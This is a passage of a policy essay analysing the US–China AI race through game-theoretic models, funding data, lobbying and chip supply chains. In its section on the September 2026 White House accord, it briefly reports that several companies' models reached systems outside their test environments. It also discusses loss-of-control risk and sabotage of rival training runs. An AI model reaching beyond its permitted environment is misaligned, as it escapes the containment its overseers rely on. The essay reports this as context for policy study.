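Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this conclusion but set out the payoffs behind it. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both states race and score 2, even if neither is greedy or aggressive. They would have scored 3 each if neither had raced. If these incentives drive the race, governments should be willing to fund frontier AI themselves if private money runs out.

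The first premise holds for every pair of states, so it can't explain why Washington worries about a Chinese lead but not a British one. A race also requires the belief that a particular state is dangerous. The realist argument therefore applies much better to the United States and China than to the United States and its partners.

### A modern statement of the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the argument in full. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to change what makes a country strong. If AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, a country's economic power will depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it has.

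They describe two levels of military advantage. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure would let its owner subdue rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A system that could find every nuclear submarine or stop every missile would undermine deterrence itself, and might give one state what they call a "strategic monopoly".

A lead could last because AI would speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and the state that started first might stay ahead for years or indefinitely. They fear that officials facing this prospect would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite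 the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

Yet Hendrycks and colleagues advise against racing for a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly degrade a training run, then openly attack power and cooling systems, and in an extreme case fire missiles at data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want states to compete in chipmaking and military AI, so the stand-off would do more to prevent a final push for monopoly than to end the competition.

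The realist conclusion therefore also assumes that going faster protects a state better than slowing its rival down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give this some support. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless, though they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If a state can't count on sabotage to slow its rival, it has more reason to speed up its own work.

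*Superintelligence Strategy* is weaker evidence about who drives the race now. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way, but that powerful corporations finance them. The original Manhattan Project was a government programme that used 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The paper's examples show that states could gain a great deal from AI, but not that states caused the spending on AI.

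### Would a lead last?

AI can already give an army an advantage, as the use of Claude to select targets in Iran shows. The realist argument is much stronger if the leader in AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the view that this is possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, thinks that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

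Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state would need a much larger lead to dominate its rivals. If AI improved through 30 levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The trailing state can stay close in several ways, such as training on the outputs of the leader's model or stealing the model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five stops the best-resourced state hackers.

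Other research also casts doubt on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier technologies, which suggests that armies would be slow to turn better AI into dominance because they depend on large numbers of weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model after spending $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for OpenAI's model. The $6 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so the real difference was smaller.

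The economist Li Gan has modelled how copying affects a lead. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month, and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G*. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a follower that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. Gan calculated from those two periods that the follower would owe about 80 per cent of its progress to copying. Nobody has measured that percentage, but it fits ChinaTalk's rough estimate that Chinese developers would trail by about twice as much without the benefits of following.

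Copying therefore weakens the case for racing. A leader gains less by going faster, because the follower soon benefits too, and the leader can stop for longer than its lead suggests. This could change if AI does so much of AI research that each advance speeds up the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that large leads might then open up, unless the gains from better algorithms shrink as the easier improvements run out.

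The realist argument doesn't depend on a lead being permanent, since even six months of superiority could matter in a war. But the usual justification for accepting extreme risks is that losing would be permanent, and a state that expects to catch up has much less to fear from coming second.

### What China is trying to do

China's national AI strategy predates the current race. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping has since called for self-reliance across AI, including chips and software. In 2024 the state launched its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

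These policies show that China wants to be strong in AI and does not trust foreign suppliers, but not that it wants to reach superintelligence first. A government that fears losing access to American chips would build its own industry even if it were content to stay a year behind.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a Chinese strategy that puts wide use of AI ahead of building the most advanced models. Through its "AI+" initiative, Beijing encourages companies to use AI throughout the economy, expecting that models built for particular commercial tasks will pay off sooner than frontier models. Cheap, openly available models should also win customers in developing countries. China had about 2 million industrial robots in its factories in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, so it could gain a great deal from AI in manufacturing even if its models lagged.

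It is unclear whether China is ahead in adopting AI, because the results of the three surveys CSIS compares differ. In the first, from 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones used generative AI. A McKinsey survey in 2025 found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese and 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI.

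According to CSIS, Chinese governments often subsidise a whole industry instead of choosing one company, and about 80 per cent of the contest for support takes place at local level. Companies then compete fiercely and earn less. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by 33 per cent between 2017 and 2024. If AI follows the same pattern, part of what looks like a national effort to beat America will be competition among Chinese companies funded by local governments.

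Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. But the story could become self-fulfilling if Beijing comes to believe that America is racing.

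However, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's ambition is not state policy. More importantly, China may favour adoption because it lacks the chips to race for frontier AI. Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's computing power from leading AI chips, so their government might emphasise factories and cheap models whatever its aims. Those aims would be easier to judge from what it did with plentiful chips than from its present strategy.

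### What the United States has done

The American government states its aim more openly. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. The plan aims to speed up innovation at home, build data centres and power supplies, and strengthen America's position abroad through diplomacy and security measures.

Officials have kept to that aim while worry about AI safety has grown. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy and of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." An earlier AI czar, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist. The change suggests that security now matters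 more in the White House, although the force must also consult AI companies, consumers and religious groups.

On 29 September Trump signed a safety accord with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four safeguards for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

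The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that the accord does not slow the race in his model, because each company still decides how much of its compute goes to research. On the day of the signing, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

This is good evidence that rivalry makes Washington reluctant to slow its companies down, but weaker evidence that Washington makes them go faster. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. They also point out that its cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted recently hired officials, who included most federal employees working on AI. A government that thought every month was vital to national survival would probably have maintained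 the controls and kept the staff.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

The realist premises can also lead to a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two purely self-interested states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence if they sufficiently feared losing control of it. Dung co-wrote this paper and two of those above, so these works are not fully independent.

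In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than defeat. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, especially when uncertainty about the outcome, *σ*, is low.

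Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states behave alike, and let *B* = 0.15/*σ*. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − e^(−*B*))/0.15 − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.85*Wq*(e^*B* − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results:

| Assumptions | Always race if *C* is below | Do as the rival does if *C* is between | Always pause if *C* is above |
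| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

Only the first range produces the race that realists describe. In the middle range, both states prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to, so distrust is the obstacle to a pause. A smaller prize makes a pause easier, which is another reason it matters how quickly rivals can copy a lead.

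An uneven race can end differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the follower races because it sees its only opportunity. The follower's chance of winning then rises from 12 to 38 per cent. Many American officials fear this outcome, and in the model their fear is justified even though the leader acted rationally.

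In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence more slowly and with perfect safety. A lasting ban would be harder to justify by self-interest because it would mean giving up the prize.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite warnings from leading scientists, polls in which most Americans see AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments set up after a British-hosted summit in 2023. Much of this evidence concerns scientists and voters, but decision-makers are the ones who must see *C* as high. The American decisions of autumn 2026 suggest that Trump either still considers the cost fairly low or doesn't trust China to pause.

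### Checking on a rival

Distrust is hard to remove when rivals don't distinguish a company from its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built a superhuman Go player, as signs of wider American capabilities. The Pentagon has since given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Beijing could therefore see private American spending as a military programme, even if the companies only wanted customers.

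States may not need to know each other's intentions, though, if they can detect cheating in time. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start by exchanging the locations of major data centres and information about what their systems can do. Gan asks how much inspection would be needed for a full agreement, under which both countries would pause AI development for 36 months but continue safety research. In Gan's example, a country scores 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if its rival finds out and resumes racing. Cheating no longer raises a country's expected score once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5.

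Detection becomes more urgent as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that needs 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start needs only 5.7 after two years, although the gap between their models hasn't changed. The countries must therefore pay for increasing monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years.

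Gan chose illustrative payoffs and costs, so these dates are not forecasts. The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable. In the model, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

Fear of catastrophe also helps less in Gan's model than in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because greater danger can make a pause more attractive but harder to enforce. If racing is extremely dangerous, a leader that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement works only until month 10.4.

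### The Pentagon and Anthropic

States sometimes put security claims ahead of a company's wishes, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying.

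The courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government did so twice, under different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reports that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

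The dispute shows that Washington will act against a leading American developer, despite shareholders' interests, to keep control over how the government uses AI. But keeping control is a different aim from developing AI quickly. A government concerned only with beating China would hesitate to shut one of its best developers out of military work. If the California court was right about retaliation, part of the motive was to punish a domestic critic, which has little to do with rivalry between states.

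The designation also did little to cut Anthropic off from private capital. The company's chief executive signed the White House accord four days after the appeals ruling, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The government could stop buying from Anthropic, but investors still funded the company and other customers still paid for its models.

### The accusation of Chinese distillation

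On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that American and Chinese officials had already discussed distillation in July, when the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

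Washington treated private companies' lead as a national asset by involving its security agencies. That fits the realist account, but the developers also wanted to stop competitors from copying their products cheaply. Because commercial and security interests coincided, the accusation isn't evidence of which mattered more to the government.

Distillation suits a Chinese company that wants a good model quickly and cheaply, whether or not its government wants to overtake America. It is a poor way to take the lead, because someone else must first have built a stronger model. If the American official is right about the importance of distillation, the United States could protect its lead better by limiting access to American models than by hurrying to build the next ones.

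## How far companies would race without government pressure

Rivalry with China gives Washington a reason to leave US AI companies alone, but it doesn't explain why they would hurry without government pressure. Commercial competition can explain much of their speed, though how much is uncertain, partly because a government can help companies in ways that don't appear in its budget.

### Private and public money

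*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January's forecasts. The American government awarded about $5.9 billion in AI grants and contracts in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). The four companies spend that much in three days, although some of this spending goes to warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI.

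Little of the public money seems to pay for frontier AI. Grants make up $5.1 billion of the total, about four-fifths of it from the health department and the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon supplied about $600 million through contracts. These figures come from public records, so they probably exclude classified programmes.

The balance is very different in China:

| | United States | China |
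| --- | --- | --- |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion |
| Direct public money | $20.4 billion in grants and contracts, 2013–2024 | About $184 billion from state guidance funds, 2000–2023 |
| AI supercomputers with a public owner or part-owner, 2025 | 41 (all of North America) | 85 |

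Guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese governments set up to earn a return and serve state priorities. They seem to have put more into AI companies than private investors did, though the figures cover different periods. In 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other new technologies. Stanford HAI's figures for private investment exclude what companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue. Even so, the speed of Chinese companies is not evidence of what they would do without the state.

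American companies get other kinds of help. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for data centres. President Trump later offered diplomatic and financial support to companies that export American AI.

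Some projects are hard to classify as private or public. At the White House, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, their plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* describes a meeting where Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed agreements to support the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI and government data to speed up science.

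Such help makes it cheaper to build quickly, but companies have strong commercial reasons to build even without it.

### Commercial reasons to hurry

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Amazon nevertheless kept its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026.

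Google has reason to race to defend its search business, regardless of what China does. Its search revenue growth slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third, and investors fear that people will ask AI instead of searching. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

The timing of investment also suggests that markets drove it more than governments did. According to Stanford HAI, worldwide private investment in AI companies fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023. The US government imposed its first sweeping controls on chip sales to China during that decline, in October 2022. If government alarm had driven investment, it should have risen. Investment recovered only after ChatGPT had attracted hundreds of millions of users, and reached $344.7 billion in 2025.

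These figures are suggestive but not decisive. They include every kind of AI company, and higher interest rates hurt technology investment generally in 2022 and 2023. The 2025 surge also came under an administration that had promised to remove obstacles for the companies.

### A race with no governments in it

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition only between companies. Three companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5 per cent, so each company decides only how much to put into capability research.

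A company that puts in half of its compute finishes in 18 months. If it puts in a quarter instead, it finishes only about four months later, because compute doubles every six months and a slower company has more of it by the later stages.

A company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ* is the strength of the contest. With *κ* = 0.075, a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent.

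Speed also makes a catastrophe more likely, because safety researchers have learned less by the time each stage arrives. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. But a company deciding whether to slow down ignores what the other two would lose, so it counts only a third of the harm its speed causes.

Gan then asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. The benefit of waiting is a fall in the hazard, meaning the monthly rates of danger added up over the whole takeoff period. The company waits only if the hazard falls by at least

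*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0825, and the contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of it.

If a common rule set one research share for all three companies, at the level best for them together, the threshold would fall to *r*, or 0.0025. It would fall because no company would lose ground by waiting and the share would be set to account for the harm to all three. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

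| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies racing | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7 per cent | 30 months | 47 per cent |
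| Two companies racing | 11 per cent | 27.7 months | 53 per cent |
| Four or five companies racing | 95 per cent | 14.6 months | 81 per cent |

The 18-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose the value of *κ* at which three racing companies would put exactly half of their compute into capability research. The gap between 18 and 69 months therefore illustrates how much commercial competition could matter but doesn't measure its actual effect.

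The method cannot separate the effect of capital from that of state rivalry, because the model contains no governments and *κ* therefore includes every other reason to hurry. If pressure from Washington made companies move faster, the calculation would count that extra speed as competition for the prize. So the model supports the claim that commercial competition could be enough to produce a fast race, but not that it is the only cause of this one.

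In the baseline, where racing carries a 75 per cent risk, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each company first had to count all the harm from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two is 65 per cent. This average falls to 44 per cent if AI is less dangerous, with racing carrying a 25 per cent risk.

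The companies would put more than half of their compute into capability research, even with no prize, if the risk of catastrophe were below about 12 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that risk are 5 to 10 per cent, although the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. A company whose leaders think the risk is small may therefore race without a prize or government pressure.

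Teams playing AI companies in a role-playing game also usually raced one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game, in which other teams played governments. The company teams often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Later the players tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and cooperation usually required a government to step in. The game was designed around a race, and the findings are its facilitators' recollections, so they illustrate how companies might race but don't test whether they would.

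### What the White House accord could change

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies made a joint commitment about safety controls. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside the companies' test environments, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

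Gan finds that the accord would make AI somewhat safer in the model without slowing the race. If the accord's audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the companies would put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. Risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 per cent.

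A pledge by one company would not achieve much either. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and risk would still be 57 per cent.

If this is roughly right, Washington affects the pace more by declining to set a rule for all companies than by pushing them. The companies could try to set such a rule themselves, but each would gain by breaking it, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might be illegal. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards could raise antitrust concerns.

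### Investors who own several competitors

Investors who own shares in several competing companies might be expected to soften competition, which the accord doesn't do. According to the theory of common ownership, they should prefer softer competition because one of their companies often gains at another's expense.

Take an investor who owns 2 per cent of company A and 2 per cent of company B. A can spend $10 billion on a new model and earn an extra $15 billion, of which $12 billion comes from customers who leave B. A gains $5 billion, so a shareholder who owned 2 per cent of A and nothing else would be $100 million better off. But A and B together lose $7 billion, which costs the investor with shares in both $140 million. (The numbers are invented.)

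The same logic applies to Gan's three companies. An investor with an equal stake in each would get the same share of the prize whichever company won, so they would want the 69-month pace. Economists have tested the theory mostly on American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same fund managers. They still disagree about whether common ownership raises fares.

MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and other investors also have stakes in more than one developer. The three companies are racing each other despite sharing an investor.

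When the same investors own stakes in several AI companies, this can soften competition only if managers care about what their shareholders own elsewhere, or if those shareholders can make them care. The people who decide how fast to go mostly have their fortunes and reputations tied up in a single company, and the common owners don't have enough control to make them care about the others. At Anthropic, for example, the founders have most of the votes.

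The shared investors also don't own the whole field. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all slowed down to please MGX, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers could take their customers.

An investor in two competing AI companies has less reason to oppose a new model when the market is growing. In the example above, the investor objects to A's new model because most of the extra revenue comes from B. If only $3 billion came from B and the other $12 billion came from businesses that had never paid for AI before, A and B together would gain $2 billion, and the investor would want A to go ahead. Investors who expect AI to take over much of the world's office work have little reason to protect today's market shares.

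Finally, an investor may buy into several developers because it can't tell which will win. One very successful stake can pay for the others, so it makes sense to finance all of them and let them compete. This is close to the opposite of what the theory predicts. When funds buy new shares in several competitors, a weaker one may stay in the race longer. In Gan's model, a race among three companies is much faster than a race between two.

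The theory would gain support if a developer with widely shared owners cut its research spending after those owners asked it to. Nothing in the public record of the funding rounds suggests that this has happened. For now, shared investors seem to speed up the race more than they slow it.

### The argument about China in Washington

American companies have often told officials that regulation would help China. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to the Senate in 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its handling of personal data. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

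Industry has since used the argument against several proposed regulations. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill among them. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would let China take the lead.

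In March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited competition with China as a reason for more data centres, more government purchases and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

Companies clearly used the argument and stood to gain from it, but the evidence that it changed policy is much weaker.

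Scale AI warned Congress about Chinese spending and won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, but the Pentagon may simply have wanted what the company sold. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed a law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2025. This shows that industry gained access to Congress, but not that it persuaded legislators.

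The fight over state AI laws is the most informative case. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China. That argument failed to persuade the Senate, which removed the ban in July. President Trump already agreed with the argument, and in December he pursued much the same aim through an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

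Officials sometimes made the argument for a decision only after taking it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, but the model's success came too late to have influenced the decision.

Good evidence supports the claim that American officials reached their own view of China. The Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI immediately alarmed American defence circles. The chip controls of October 2022 came the month before ChatGPT was released, and Transformer cites reporting that traces them to a few officials and researchers, several of whom had worked at a Washington think tank. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", and Oracle and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed them. The government probably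 would not have closed one of the companies' largest markets if it were only repeating what they told it.

The officials had some ties to the industry, however. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission that urged tighter controls in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, funded the think tank. (Transformer discloses that the same foundation, under a new name, is its own main funder. Its article also draws on a paper that the article's author co-wrote.) Sacks and other Trump officials came to the White House directly from technology investment.

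Companies also disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology everywhere. Each recommends the policy that suits its business and appeals to a fear officials already have. As Samm Sacks, a China specialist, puts it, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Companies therefore probably had more influence over how Washington responded to the fear of China than over the fear itself. They were most successful when their goals matched the administration's politics, as with deregulation under Trump. Both sides gained in those cases, much as the theory of state platform capitalism would predict, so it is hard to tell which side was using the other.

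### American customers of Chinese models

American companies that buy AI pay less attention to the rivalry than those that sell it. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A customer that runs one on American machines can avoid paying the developer and keep its data in the United States.

Sacks has defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology instead of China's. By that standard, Washington loses a little each time an American company switches to a Chinese model, but the company saves money. American companies' interests also differ from one another, because OpenAI and Anthropic lose a customer while Nvidia still sells the chips if the model runs in an American data centre. Developers who call Chinese models a security risk may be right, but they would also profit from a ban on them.

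Part of what people call the race between the United States and China is ordinary competition for customers, which would continue even if both governments lost interest in the race. An American developer has a reason to hurry because it must stay well ahead of free products to justify its prices.

In theory, open publication could have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, companies slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every research finding immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Chinese developers share far less than that, since they release finished models but can keep their research to themselves. The leading American developers publish much less than the Chinese do.

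This tie also does little to make either government more cautious. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new models, but it can't switch off a copy already running in an American data centre. Airbnb would have time to find a replacement, so it has little reason to lobby for better relations with China.

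## Chip supply as mutual dependence and as leverage

Airbnb can keep running a Chinese model whatever Beijing decides, but every AI developer needs new chips, and several governments can block their delivery. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China each supply something that the others can't soon replace.

### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia's engineers design a processor in California using specialised software, mostly from American firms. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan with ASML's lithography machines. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Server makers build the chips into racks, and cloud companies link the racks with fibre-optic cable.

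China's leverage comes from raw materials. Gallium goes into some chips, rare earth magnets into chipmaking machines, and germanium into the core of fiber-optic cables. Rhodium Group notes that one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much cable as an ordinary server rack.

The table adds memory makers and minerals to the shares already given for TSMC and ASML. The memory and germanium figures come from Rhodium Group, and the Nvidia figure comes from Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The rare earth figure is an International Energy Agency estimate reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), and the gallium figure is a US Geological Survey estimate reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

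| Link in the chain | Who controls it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | About 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market before the export controls |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Almost all of those for advanced chips |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 92 per cent of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 85 per cent |
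| | Micron (United States) | About 15 per cent |
| Refined magnet rare earths | China | 91 per cent |
| Primary gallium | China | 99 per cent |
| Germanium | China | About 79 per cent |

China mines only 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, so its hold on supply comes more from refining than from geology. Other countries could build refineries and open mines, but a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average.

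### How a hub becomes a weapon

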